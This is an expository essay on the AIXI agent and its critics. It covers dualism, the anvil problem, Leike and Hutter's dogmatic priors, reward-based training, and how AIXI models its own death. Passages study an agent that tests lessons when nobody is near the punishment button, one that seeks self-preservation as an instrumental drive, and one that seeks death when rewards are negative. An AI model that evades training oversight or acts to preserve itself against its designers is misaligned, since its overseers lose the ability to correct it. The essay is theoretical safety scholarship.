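The chess comparison can be used against the defense. Perfect play is defined by the game tree, which doesn't include the clock. In a game with five minutes a side, a player who tried to search the whole tree would run out of time on the first move, so the right ideal for that game has to include the time limit. The critics think every physical agent is in a similar position, because the way it computes affects what happens to it.

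Legg and Hutter's formula also leaves out the agent's body. It scores a policy, which specifies an action for every possible history, including histories in which an anvil has just landed on the agent. Two robots that compute the same policy get the same score, even if one has a steel case and the other would break easily. AIXI's top score is not evidence against the critics, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from Hutter's theory of AIXI.

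Legg and Hutter have a reply to some of the critics' examples. In an example of their own, a questioner lays twenty \$10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round any intelligent player will be saying yes every time, but in that round the questioner shoots whoever says yes. An unintelligent player who says no survives by luck. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because they judge a choice by what the agent could have known. By that standard, AIXI is not at fault if it dies of something its experience gave no sign of. The standard defends AIXI less well in the anvil example, because a person who has seen what anvils do to other people has all the evidence she needs to know what one would do to her.

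Legg and Hutter also saw that the line between agent and world is artificial in places. They grant that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the world, and that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret it. They make the goal system part of the environment for convenience. If the agent had complete control over its rewards, they write, the framework would become meaningless, because the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward.

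Hutter makes a similar admission about robots. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, with no time to learn from the mistake. He concludes that an autonomous robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to survive, as animals have reflexes. The AIXI formula contains no such ability, so for a robot it is at best part of the specification.

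A defender can still say that AIXI is the right ideal for an agent whose computation nothing can disturb. Demski and Garrabrant would agree, since they regard AIXI as a good theory of Alexei, the video-game player, but they would add that nobody will ever build an agent like Alexei.

### The dogmatic prior

The specification defense also requires AIXI to be the best agent in some sense that does not depend on arbitrary choices. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the existing proofs do not establish this, and they described their results as "entirely negative".

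The length of a program depends on the programming language, or strictly on the universal Turing machine that runs it. The choice of language hardly matters for Solomonoff induction, where changing it adds at most a constant to the number of mistakes because incoming data correct a bad prior. AIXI lacks this protection because it observes only the results of the actions it takes. If a bad prior leads it to avoid a safe action, it doesn't find out that the action was safe.

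Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy P, and imagine an environment that behaves just like AIXI's ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows P. At the first departure from P, it gives zero reward forever. Call this environment $\nu$, give it a weight of 0.99, and leave 0.01 for the ordinary mixture:

$$\xi'=0.99\,\nu+0.01\,\xi$$

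Every environment in the hypothesis class still has some weight, so $\xi'$ is a legitimate universal mixture. Suppose future reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P is worth 0.1.

| | Value in $\nu$ (weight 0.99) | Value in $\xi$ (weight 0.01) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow P | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Depart from P | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.01 |

AIXI follows P. While it does, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything that happens, so by Bayes's rule the weights stay at 0.99 and 0.01 however long the agent runs. It will stop following P only if P's expected future reward falls to about 0.01 or less.

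In the earlier two-button example, P could be "always press right", which gives a reward of 0.4 each time. AIXI with the ordinary weights tried the left button first. With the dogmatic prior, it would only ever press right, even if the left button gave a reward of 1 every time. Leike and Hutter describe a case where AIXI must predict a sequence of bits and P gets only every third bit right. AIXI then does worse than an agent that guesses at random.

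The critics argued that evidence cannot help AIXI when its hypothesis class lacks the true hypothesis, but here evidence does not help even though the class contains it.

A programming language with this effect need not look very strange. It has to make the program for $\nu$ very short and put about seven extra bits in front of every other program. Requiring that a short program can translate between the language and some standard one may not exclude such languages, because translation in one direction takes only about seven bits and, if P is a simple policy, the other direction need not take many more. Leike and Hutter add that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard language. Markus Müller's earlier attempt to identify natural universal machines mathematically had also failed.

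Leike and Hutter's second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. Every program in the new language begins with a string of $m$ bits, which scrambles the agent's $m$ actions before the environment receives them. AIXI averages over all possible strings, so each sequence of actions is equally likely to reach the environment, whatever AIXI does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward and counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter accept that this language is unnatural, since even its shortest program has more bits than the agent has cycles.

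### What is left of AIXI's optimality

These results undermine Legg's yardstick. AIXI gets the top score only if the measure and the agent use the same language. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum on the ordinary measure, a result Leike and Hutter present under the heading "Some AIXIs are Stupid". And for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a version of the measure on which it scores almost as high as any agent can.

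Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In 2012 he still listed this among the theory's main results. The result is true, but Leike and Hutter show that it holds for every policy. For any foolish policy and cleverer rival, AIXI's class of environments includes one where, once the two choose differently, the foolish choice leads to a reward of 1 forever and the clever choice to 0 forever. The rival therefore cannot do at least as well in every environment.

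After reviewing the other proposed criteria, Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of language. They call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence but say it may still serve as a gold standard.

Some guarantees still hold. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it actually follows. If it cares only about the next reward, it also succeeds at predicting sequences, because threats about the distant future cannot deter it. A Bayesian agent of this type also comes to act optimally if it looks further and further ahead, observes the full state of its environment, and can always return to earlier states. The last condition fails in a world where an anvil can destroy the agent.

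The third specialist had already pointed out the underlying weakness in the comments on Bensinger's draft. Agents like AIXI stop exploring at some point, and an environment can appear safe to them before it changes. Tor Lattimore, another of Hutter's co-authors, designed an agent called BayesExp that explores more. In every computable environment, its performance approaches the best possible on average, whatever the language. But Leike and Hutter doubt that this is the right goal. BayesExp has to take actions that it believes to be extremely damaging or dangerous, which makes it a poor remedy for a machine that can break. An agent can also meet the goal by walking into a trap where even the best policy earns very little.

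None of this proves that dualism is a mistake. Leike and Hutter say that dogmatic priors can affect Bayesian reinforcement learners in general, and an agent that knew it was part of the world would still need a prior. But the specification defense loses its best argument for trusting the definition, which was that AIXI is provably the best possible agent. Its defenders now have to say which language they mean and why.

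A defender might try to use the dogmatic prior to protect AIXI, by choosing a P that avoids anvils. AIXI would then avoid them without understanding why, and would never test its false belief. But P would already have to contain all the caution, and AIXI would add none of its own as long as P kept earning a modest reward.

### Bennett's "computational dualism"

Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University thinks the result exposes a kind of dualism. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), he argues that AI researchers treat software as a mind and hardware as its body. Descartes thought that mind and body met in the pineal gland, and Bennett compares the interpreter that turns a program into physical behavior to that gland.

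Bennett writes $f_1$ for the software, $f_2$ for the interpreter and $f_3$ for the world in which the agent pursues its goals. The agent's performance depends on $f_3(f_2(f_1))$. In Hutter's theory, AIXI is the best choice of $f_1$, but $f_1$ affects the world only through $f_2$, so a claim about $f_1$ alone depends on an unstated interpreter. Bennett treats Leike and Hutter's theorem as one instance of this general problem, which he argues makes any claim about the intelligence of software subjective.

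Bennett's alternative removes the boundary between agent and environment. He starts from a set of possible states of the world and describes a task by its inputs and correct outputs. A policy is a constraint on outputs, and the agent's body determines which constraints it can express. An agent should choose the weakest policy that fits its past examples, meaning the one that rules out the least, whereas AIXI would favor the simplest. Bennett derives an upper bound on intelligence from this and expects artificial general intelligence to be safer but more limited than theorists have supposed.

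The argument from Leike and Hutter's theorem is weaker than it looks because the universal machine in their proofs is a mathematical device for assigning weights to hypotheses, not the hardware that runs AIXI. Moving the same agent to a different physical computer would leave those weights unchanged. Bennett himself says that his three functions involve a "significant abuse of notation".

Bennett's own bound also depends on a choice, because he assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He argues that any other assumption would mean the environment favors some goals over others. Legg and Hutter deliberately avoided equal weights, and a reader who shares their preference for simple environments has no reason to accept his. Bennett's framework places the agent inside the world, as the critics of AIXI want, but it still requires deciding in advance which situations matter most.

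## The defense that dualism does no harm in practice

AIXI's defenders also argue that an agent can be wrong about its own nature and still look after itself. If so, the critics have shown that AIXI holds a false belief, but not that this belief makes it fail.

On LessWrong, the forum where much of the dispute took place, Cole Wyeth has twice described his conversations with Hutter about this. According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head. The arguments attributed to Hutter below are Wyeth's summaries, and Wyeth says he cannot predict how Hutter would respond to Bensinger's dialogue. Xia defends AIXI in that dialogue, but Bensinger warns in *The Problem with AIXI* that Xia does not necessarily share Hutter's views.

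Wyeth and Hutter write that it would "presumably be important" for an artificial general intelligence to know that it exists within its environment and that its computations obey the laws of physics. Their written statement is about what a machine should know, while the reported view is about what it would do. The two are compatible, because a machine might cope without that knowledge.

### Belief in souls

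According to Wyeth, Hutter argues that people used to believe in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. Thinking of their minds as separate from their bodies did not make them careless with their bodies, so it need not make AIXI careless either.

One commenter replied to Wyeth that people are protected by a strong instinct to avoid injuries, which hurt whatever the injured person believes about the soul. The commenter also suspected that dualism had done some harm. Christian doctrine seemed to offer a shortcut to heaven, which was to accept baptism and die before sinning again, and the commenter thought the early church had to condemn suicide explicitly for this reason.

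A reader of *The Problem with AIXI* with the username V_V doubted that religious people who say death leads to a better place act on that belief at all. V_V pointed out that they wear helmets where heavy objects might fall on them and go to the hospital when they are sick, and argued that a ban on suicide does not explain so much effort to stay alive. V_V concluded that they behave as if death were bad.

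V_V was answering Bensinger, who had compared AIXI to people who expect an afterlife, but the observation also weakens Hutter's analogy. If believers were safe because they did not act on their dualism, we can infer little from their example about AIXI, which computes every action from its stated beliefs.

### Pain as a substitute for self-knowledge

Another commenter pointed out that people who feel no pain make mistakes like the one with the anvil. Some poke themselves in the eye to see how others react, and go blind. Others jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on an injured foot until it turns septic and they lose the leg. The commenter was disputing the argument, which Bensinger had made, that a better algorithm must exist because humans avoid anvils. The example therefore counts against Bensinger as well as Hutter. It suggests that a correct view of your own body may not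 be enough to keep you safe.

Wyeth answered that engineers can give AIXI an equivalent of pain, because they control its reward and can lower it whenever the robot risks damaging itself. The first commenter objected that it could be difficult to explain to AIXI what its body is, since it starts out considering every possible set of physical laws. Wyeth replied that no explanation is necessary, because anyone who builds such a machine has to build a reward mechanism anyway, and sensors in the robot's body can feed into it. The commenter accepted this, reasoning that AIXI could receive pain signals long before it knew what they meant and learn to avoid them as its model of the world improved.

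Pain works well as a warning about anvils because it comes in degrees. Harder knocks hurt more, so a good predictor can work out roughly what an anvil would do without having felt one. Pain is less useful against damage that gives no such warning. Hutter's own published example of a mistake that a robot makes only once is letting its battery die. For pain to warn of this, an engineer would have to anticipate the problem and install a special sensor.

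In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, a reader called Peterdjones said that a suicidally foolish AIXI would only waste money, and that pain protects most people well enough. Bensinger replied that pain does not stop people from texting while driving. He argued that when people fail to reason about death in the abstract, they depend on evolution, which determined what hurts, or on an adult who watches them. A dualist machine would depend on its engineers in the same way, which would limit how far it could outperform humans.

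Peterdjones answered that people tolerate some risk because removing it would require giving up too much, and that designers could aim for a similar balance. Peterdjones also saw no reason why safety training should limit intelligence. Bensinger's argument seems hasty, because a machine could need help with its own safety and still be far better than people at chemistry. His worry is more convincing for a machine that works where no engineer can foresee the hazards.

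The whole exchange is about behavior. A pain signal adds no hypothesis to AIXI's class, so it does not answer the charge about belief. Wyeth says Hutter's argument did not convince him at first, and he still thinks AIXI needs some modification and care. He eventually traced their disagreement to two slightly different definitions of what AIXI does after a history containing actions it would not have chosen. Fox's short wiki entry, *Anvil Problem*, mentions the resulting proposal that redefining this behavior may patch the problem "in practice".

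### A body seen through a camera

In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Wyeth also reports Hutter's view that an agent will form a model of itself by watching its own actions. A person writing on paper can read the words and see the hand holding the pen, and AIXI could similarly watch its robot arm through a camera.

This argument concerns belief. AIXI's hypotheses have to explain its percepts but not its actions, which they take as input. Once the arm appears in the camera image, a short program that predicts the image will probably describe the arm, the motors that move it and the wires that lead to the motors. In Wyeth's summary, AIXI would come to model all its hardware "except perhaps the part that produces and stores those action bits". That exception is important because the critics worry about what happens when an anvil lands on that part.

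Specialist #2, one of the anonymous specialists who commented on Bensinger's drafts, also expected AIXI to learn about its body by observing it. AIXI could never model itself perfectly, but its approximations would keep improving and be good enough for it to speculate about modifying itself. The specialist compared AIXI to a child who starts with an egocentric view of the world and slowly learns that an objective one is more useful.

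Bensinger answers that an agent can model its body accurately without believing that its thinking depends on that body. He had already made this point against Xia's proposal to mount a scanner over AIXI's circuits. In *The Problem with AIXI* he describes how such an agent could still go wrong. It would notice that its decisions go together with movements of the arm, but would treat the decisions as separate from the physical causes of the movement. It might then, in effect, take itself for an immortal lump trapped inside the machine. It might expect that if the machine were smashed, it would go on lifting objects by telepathy, perhaps heavier ones than before because the clumsy robot would be out of the way. Some people reason like this about the brain, accepting that partial damage impairs the mind but still believing that complete destruction sets it free.

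A reader called dankane thought that AIXI could get much closer to the truth. Suppose it finds a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. It could make a trivial change to BRAIN, so that the two outputs differ at some unimportant moment, and see which output the robot follows. The robot would follow BRAIN's, and AIXI could conclude that its choices affect the world only through this computer.

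Bensinger found the scenario reasonable but replied that BRAIN would "always be just a tool" to AIXI, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. He argued that people are much more careful when they experiment on something they believe to be themselves. AIXI would not expect any change to BRAIN to destroy its stream of percepts, he said, and it could not predict unfamiliar changes to its own mind from what it had seen happen to others. Dankane answered that AIXI would still expect to lose its influence on its percepts if it lost BRAIN, and that this was reason enough to be careful.

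Dankane's reply works for behavior under two conditions. AIXI must believe that its choices can affect its rewards only through BRAIN, and it must expect less reward without that influence than with it. The second condition would fail if AIXI received the same steady reward whatever it did, because it would then expect to lose no reward by losing BRAIN.

Another reader, itaibn0, proposed a way for AIXI to learn the first condition from experience. Engineers could run a single AIXI on several machines in different cities, all sharing their data. If one machine were destroyed, AIXI would lose its sensors and control in that city, but it would keep running on the others and could learn from the loss. Someone asked why AIXI should mind losing a machine. Itaibn0 replied that even an agent with a correct view of itself should not mind unless the loss made its goals harder to achieve. Itaibn0 claimed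 only that AIXI could handle the possible destruction of its machines sensibly, and conceded that it might still do something foolish, such as cutting the cables between them.

Whether AIXI would extend such lessons to its last remaining machine depends on which programs are shortest. A reader called Cyan argued that a program for the telepathy hypothesis should be long, because it has to describe ordinary physics and then use extra bits to make an exception for the one piece of matter that runs AIXI. Itaibn0, who had defended AIXI on the other point, replied that every program to which AIXI gives much weight must already single out that piece of matter, because it has to specify where AIXI's percepts come from. Cyan thought this special treatment was harmless, since an agent can learn it and it fits ordinary physics. Neither reader calculated how many extra bits the telepathy hypothesis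 would need.

### Fatal first mistakes

Specialist #1, commenting on an earlier essay by Bensinger, did not deny that AIXI might drop an anvil on itself before learning that this is bad. The specialist argued that any learning agent, including a human, might do the same, and that knowing its own algorithm would not help.

Bensinger's reply to Peterdjones in *The Problem with AIXI* also answers this defense. He distinguishes mistakes caused by too little data from those caused by a biased prior. A newborn may drop an anvil on herself because she has never seen one hurt anybody, whereas a dualist may have seen it happen many times and still not conclude that an anvil could hurt her. Hutter's theory includes an agent called AIMU, which knows its true environment from the start and so never errs through ignorance. AIXI is supposed to differ from AIMU only in what it has yet to learn, so if a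 physical AIXI also errs because of its prior, it loses its claim to be the standard for learning. Bensinger adds that designers may be able to remove the bias, though nobody can fully remove an agent's ignorance.

Bensinger conceded some points to Cyan, the reader whose children had needed constant protection from their own mistakes. He agreed that a correct view of oneself may be necessary for reasoning about changes to oneself but is not sufficient, because an agent also needs plenty of representative data. He also wrote that if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one, then his criticism is "very wrong". He cares about whether AIXI ever "grows up into a consistently rational agent". An inexperienced AIXI that destroys itself is therefore weak evidence for the critics, who need a case where AIXI has had every chance to learn and still gets it wrong.

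### Bringing AIXI up

Specialist #1 thought that AIXI's designers could teach it as adults teach children. They would give it a very low reward whenever it tried something dangerous, deceive it where necessary, and later show it how to do some dangerous things safely. This might be easier than parenting in one respect, because AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be worth the risk, whereas teenagers take risks just to explore. The specialist admitted that keeping this up over long periods might be very hard.

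In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger raises three objections to Xia's similar plan that also apply here: trainers may not recognize every danger, small punishments may not outweigh an expected reward, and AIXI may test what it was taught when nobody is near the button.

An example shows why small punishments fail. Suppose that AIXI has 100 cycles left, can receive a reward of at most 1 in each, and expects a total of 60 if it stays away from a cliff. It assigns probability $p$ to the hypothesis that jumping off leads to the full 100. If training has taught it only that jumping loses about 5 units of reward, it expects 55 from jumping if the hypothesis is false. Its expected reward from jumping is then $100p+55(1-p)$, which exceeds 60 when $p$ is above 1/9. If training has instead taught it to expect no further reward from jumping if the hypothesis is false, it jumps only when $p$ is above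 0.6.

Xia first suggests punishments that grow toward infinity as AIXI nears the cliff's edge. Bensinger points out that an infinite loss would outweigh everything else however improbable it was, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. Xia then settles for a very large but finite punishment. That may keep AIXI off the cliff, and it gives AIXI roughly the right estimate of how bad a fall would be, but for the wrong reason, because AIXI expects the loss to come from its trainers.

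Some dangers could also prevent AIXI from learning from punishment. If its trainers punish it for tampering with its own memory, the tampering may erase the memory of the punishment. Xia would therefore punish it for coming close to tampering, which raises the same difficulties as the cliff.

Xia's most extravagant idea is to start AIXI's life in a simulated hell. AIXI would then suspect that destroying its body would send it back there, and would protect its body. Xia argues that the fear of death matters more than the reason for it. Bensinger replies that if the fear is strong enough to stop AIXI from ever testing this belief, it may also scare AIXI away from harmless things. If AIXI does gather evidence, it will find out that humans once put it in an unpleasant chamber and that this has nothing to do with whether its body is destroyed.

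He would rather start with the beliefs, because an artificial fear of death does not correct them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent that understands its situation has a reason to stay intact for almost any goal. Correct beliefs therefore tend to produce a fear of death.

AIXI may settle on a view of the world that fits everything it sees and that only actions it never takes would refute. Bensinger saw this as a danger, but Specialist #1 saw it as an advantage. Leike and Hutter later proved that it can happen, using the dogmatic prior. This is a good answer to Bensinger's prediction that AIXI will test its lessons, as long as AIXI expects the test to lose it a lot of reward. AIXI would expect to lose little by standing near a cliff while nobody is watching, so it may well try that.

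The specialist also suggested a pessimistic version of AIXI, which might be very easy to control and still very capable, although its trainers would have to push it to act at all. By proposing a different agent, the specialist in effect conceded that AIXI as defined is harder to keep safe.

None of this training is meant to correct AIXI's beliefs about itself. Neither Bensinger nor Specialist #1 could determine by argument how often the training would fail in a real machine, which is an engineering question.

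### Whether the problem begins only above human level

Specialist #2 called Bensinger's dialogue thoughtful but found it relevant only to an AIXI far more intelligent than humans. The specialist wrote that nothing in it showed AIXI would run into trouble before that, and compared the issue to the hard problem of consciousness (why physical processes give rise to experience), which engineers can ignore when they build an intelligent machine.

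Both specialists added that humans do not fully understand themselves either. Specialist #1 suspected that no agent can, but gave no formal version of the claim. Specialist #2 thought that an agent could do most of its thinking about modifying itself without fully understanding itself. The exceptions were questions about the limits of one's own reasoning, like those in Gödel's theorems, which neither machines nor humans can answer.

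Bensinger objects, as in his example of the hallucinogen, that AIXI lacks even the rough hypotheses people have about their own minds, however much data and computing power it gets. He never asked for full self-understanding, and in *The Problem with AIXI* he says that his knowledge of his own brain is "pretty limited".

The claim about human level also fits some of the critics' examples better than others. Redesigning one's own reasoning is an advanced skill, and an AIXI of modest ability might never attempt it. But anvils and cliffs are dangerous to toddlers, and a flat battery can stop a very simple robot. Specialist #2 can set aside the anvil, cliff and battery examples only if the camera argument or the training argument succeeds.

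Bensinger thinks that a dualist agent could perhaps avoid volcanoes, but that it or its programmers would have to remove the dualism before it could make much progress in improving itself. So he and Specialist #2 both expect the serious trouble at a late stage, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to look for a different theory now. Fox grants that the missing self-model can look like "a mere detail" that any abstract theory has to leave out, but still considers self-analysis essential for researchers who want a future machine to keep its goals while it changes itself.

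Specialist #2 doubted that verbal arguments of this kind could prove much on either side and wanted more formal work, such as a proof or disproof that the right experience could make AIXI almost certain it was about to die.

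## Whether AIXI can expect its own death

Specialist #2 asks whether the right experience could make AIXI almost certain that it is about to die. The question comes from Bensinger's claim that no experience could. In 2016, Hutter and two co-authors proved that AIXI can represent its own death, but that it expects death less and less the longer it survives.

### Programs that stop

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger argues that AIXI will never strongly expect its percepts to end, because it gives more weight to shorter programs. When a falling anvil fills AIXI's camera image, some of the programs that fit everything it has perceived so far go on printing percepts, and others halt. Halting takes an extra instruction that isn't needed to fit AIXI's record so far. A shorter program without that instruction fits the record just as well and therefore has more weight.

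Xia proposes that the programs print 0, 1 or 2, with 2 meaning death, and that the designers delete every program that prints anything else after a 2. Bensinger again replies that a program that prints the familiar data and then 2s forever is longer than at least one program that continues with 0s and 1s.

Xia then offers a counterexample. After the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor should give a high probability to 2 followed by zeros forever, although it has never seen a zero. Bensinger first objects that death is stranger than a zero, more like finding the word "pineapple" in a list of numbers. When Xia insists that endless zeros are close enough to death, he replies that AIXI's experience before it jumps off a cliff will be a complicated mix of observations and rewards, unlike the neat countdown in her example. Every run of zeros and every punishment in it will have ended, so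 the simplest program that reproduces it is unlikely to predict unending zeros after the jump. He compares AIXI to a person whose toaster has burned her several times in one morning, and who would not conclude that making toast might end the universe.

Xia also suggests deleting every program in which good rewards continue after a clear sign of imminent death. Bensinger points out that someone would have to list in advance every pattern of pixels a webcam might show just before AIXI dies.

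The length argument shows which program has more weight but not how much more. If the program that stops is one bit longer, it has half the weight of the other, and an agent that considered only these two would put the chance of death at one in three. If it is ten bits longer, the chance would be about one in a thousand. Even that small chance could keep AIXI from dropping the anvil if it had nothing to gain by dropping it.

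Bensinger also assumes that a program needs an extra instruction to stop. Wyeth, in *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, calls the discussion of death "somewhat incorrect" because it leaves out programs that print a finite number of percepts and then run forever without printing another. Suppose a program simulates a laboratory, finds the robot's camera chip and prints whatever the chip records. When the anvil crushes the chip, the program keeps searching for it and never prints again. To continue printing, the program would need extra bits for a rule about what to print once the chip was gone. Cyan's argument that the telepathy hypothesis needs a long program rests on a similar idea. Nobody has shown that such programs are the shortest that fit what a robot would see.

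### The specialists' replies

Specialist #1 saw no real difference between receiving no more percepts and receiving "black" or "nothing" forever with a fixed reward, possibly the lowest. AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable environment of this kind, including one with a cliff and permanent darkness at the bottom. The specialist thought it somewhat arbitrary which of these outcomes people call death.

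This is a good answer to the claim that AIXI cannot represent death, but it does not answer the length argument, which Bensinger had already applied to endless null percepts. In a comment under the dialogue, he added that even a program that halts describes everything coming to an end, AIXI included, rather than a world without AIXI. The distinction does not matter to an agent that cares only about its own rewards, but it would matter to designers who wanted the agent to care about what happens after its destruction.

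Specialist #2 replied that AIXI's hypotheses already include programs that stop. Before it has any experience, AIXI gives dying in cycle $t$ a probability of about $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $t$. The number 1,048,576 has a short description because it is $2^{20}$, while a typical number of that size takes 20 bits or more to describe. AIXI would therefore initially consider death much more likely in cycle 1,048,576 than in cycle 1,383,917. These initial probabilities don't depend on dangers such as anvils, and only experience could connect the two. The specialist thought that suitable experience could bring AIXI's estimated probability of death arbitrarily close to 1, but had no proof.

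Xia had also argued that AIXI already treats the end of its planned lifetime as death, since it ignores all rewards after cycle $m$. Bensinger answered that the programmer chooses $m$ in advance, whereas an accident can happen at any time. The specialist corrected Xia's assumption of a fixed lifetime, saying that it is only a simplification for teaching and that the full theory uses discounting, which gives later rewards less weight.

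### Missing probability as the chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, turned the idea of stopping programs into a definition of death. An environment that may stop has a semimeasure loss, the probability missing from its predictions of the next percept:

$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the agent's latest action, and the sum covers every possible next percept $e$. If an environment gives one percept a probability of 0.6, another 0.3 and all others zero, its semimeasure loss is 0.1.

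Hutter included such environments because he had to, not to model death. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will print forever, so nobody can list the programs that never stop and leave out the rest.

Martin and colleagues interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They define death as the end of the cycle of actions and percepts. The cycle ends if the next percept never arrives, because the agent's policy then has nothing to respond to. The definition is general because, for any sequence of death risks over time, some environment has exactly those losses.

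They then prove that this kind of death is equivalent to one much like Specialist #1's endless "nothing". For each environment with missing probability, they construct another with one additional percept, the death-percept, which has a reward of 0. The death-percept appears with exactly the missing probability and then repeats forever. Every policy has the same value in both environments, so AIXI acts as if death were an endless series of zero rewards, although nobody has programmed it with a concept of death. Specialist #1 was right to treat the two cases as equivalent, provided that the fixed reward is 0.

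The equivalence depends on how AIXI adds up its rewards. Hutter's one-line formula counts only programs that print every percept up to the last cycle $m$. Suppose $m$ is 10 and a program gives a reward of 1 in each of the first nine cycles and then stops. Under Hutter's formula, that program contributes nothing to AIXI's total because it never prints the tenth percept. Martin and colleagues use a later definition, which weights each reward by the probability that the agent lives to receive it, so the nine rewards count in full.

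### Why the sign of the rewards matters

Death is always worth 0, so the agent avoids or seeks it depending on whether the rewards of living are positive or negative. Martin and colleagues prove this for AIMU, the agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, AIMU avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, as long as another action offers some expected reward. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever it can.

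Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.3 at every step, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Living forever is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3 and death is worth 0, so the agent stays alive. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the value of living forever to −0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = −7 but leaves death at 0, so the agent seeks death.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change which policy is best, because every endless future loses the same total. The same would be true here if the designers had made death a state of the environment with its own reward. The reward for being dead would fall from 0 to −1 per step, death would be worth −10, and the agent would still prefer to live.

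| | Living | Death as missing probability | Death as a state with its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Every reward lowered by 1 | −7 | 0 | −10 |

With Hutter's chess rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent that expected its future losses to outweigh its wins would prefer to die.

The result helps AIXI's defenders if rewards run from 0 to 1, the usual choice in the theory. Death is then the worst possible outcome, and AIXI has a reason to avoid it that does not depend on a trainer. But this caution comes from the choice of reward range, which has nothing to do with the agent's task. A trainer who used negative rewards as punishments could make death more attractive.

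Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use the convention as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it could, and would not make itself more intelligent first. They admit that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a serious design problem.

### What AIXI learns from surviving

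Unlike AIMU, which knows the risks it faces, AIXI has to estimate them. Martin and colleagues compare each risky environment with a safe version of it, made by scaling up the probabilities of the percepts until they add up to one. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the safe version gives 0.67 and 0.33. The safe version gives every percept at least as high a probability as the risky one does, so by Bayes's rule the risky environment can never gain weight relative to its safe version, and it loses weight each time the agent survives a risk.

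A smaller example shows how quickly this can happen. An agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, it cannot die, and under the other, it has a 10 percent chance of dying in each step. After it has survived $n$ steps, the risky hypothesis has weight $0.9^n/(1+0.9^n)$, and the agent's expected chance of dying in the next step is a tenth of that weight.

| Steps survived | Weight of risky hypothesis | Expected chance of death in next step |
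|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 37% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the risky hypothesis is true, the real chance of death in the twenty-first step is still 10 percent, about nine times the agent's estimate. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect. Only the agent's own death could be evidence for the risky environment over the safe one, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

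The agent's reasoning is correct. If 1,000 such agents start in a safe world and 1,000 in a risky one, then after 20 steps all of the first group and about 122 of the second are still alive. The risky world then contains about 11 percent of the survivors, which is the weight that each survivor gives to the risky hypothesis. A person who started with the same two hypotheses and knew only that she had survived should draw the same conclusion.

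People also have evidence from seeing others die, though. Bensinger argued that AIXI could not draw conclusions about itself from the destruction of an identical machine, and the comparison between risky and safe environments partly supports him. Both versions predict that AIXI will see an anvil crush another machine, so seeing it cannot shift weight from the safe version to the risky one. It might still raise AIXI's overall estimate of its chance of death by eliminating other programs, such as those in which machines withstand anvils. The size of any increase would depend on which programs are left and how long they are.

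Martin and colleagues also prove that, for the actions AIXI takes, its estimate of its chance of death goes to zero in the long run, whatever the true risk. In a safe environment, zero is the correct estimate. Where every step carries a 10 percent risk, an agent has no chance of living forever, so how its estimate declines while it is alive matters more than the limit.

AIXI can still believe that an action it never takes would kill it. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". They give the example of an environment with a safe action and a cliff. If AIXI always takes the safe action, its experience fits equally well with the cliff being deadly or harmless, so it keeps its initial belief that the cliff might kill it.

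This is the kind of untested belief that Specialist #1 counted as an advantage. The belief does not fully protect AIXI, which will still jump if it expects a large enough reward at the bottom. If it survives the jump, it becomes more confident that it cannot die.

### Whether the missing probability means death or ignorance

All of these results depend on treating missing probability, or semimeasure loss, as a chance of death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question this interpretation, which Hutter had helped to develop. A program that stops printing may represent a hypothesis that the agent dies, or it may be a poor predictor that has run out of predictions, in which case the missing probability represents total ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with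 a chance of death.

The usual way to remove the loss is Solomonoff's normalization, which roughly means ignoring the programs that have stopped producing output and scaling up the predictions of the others. An AIXI that used it would assign zero probability to its percepts ending, much as Bensinger claimed. It could still consider a future of endless darkness and zero reward, as Specialist #1 described.

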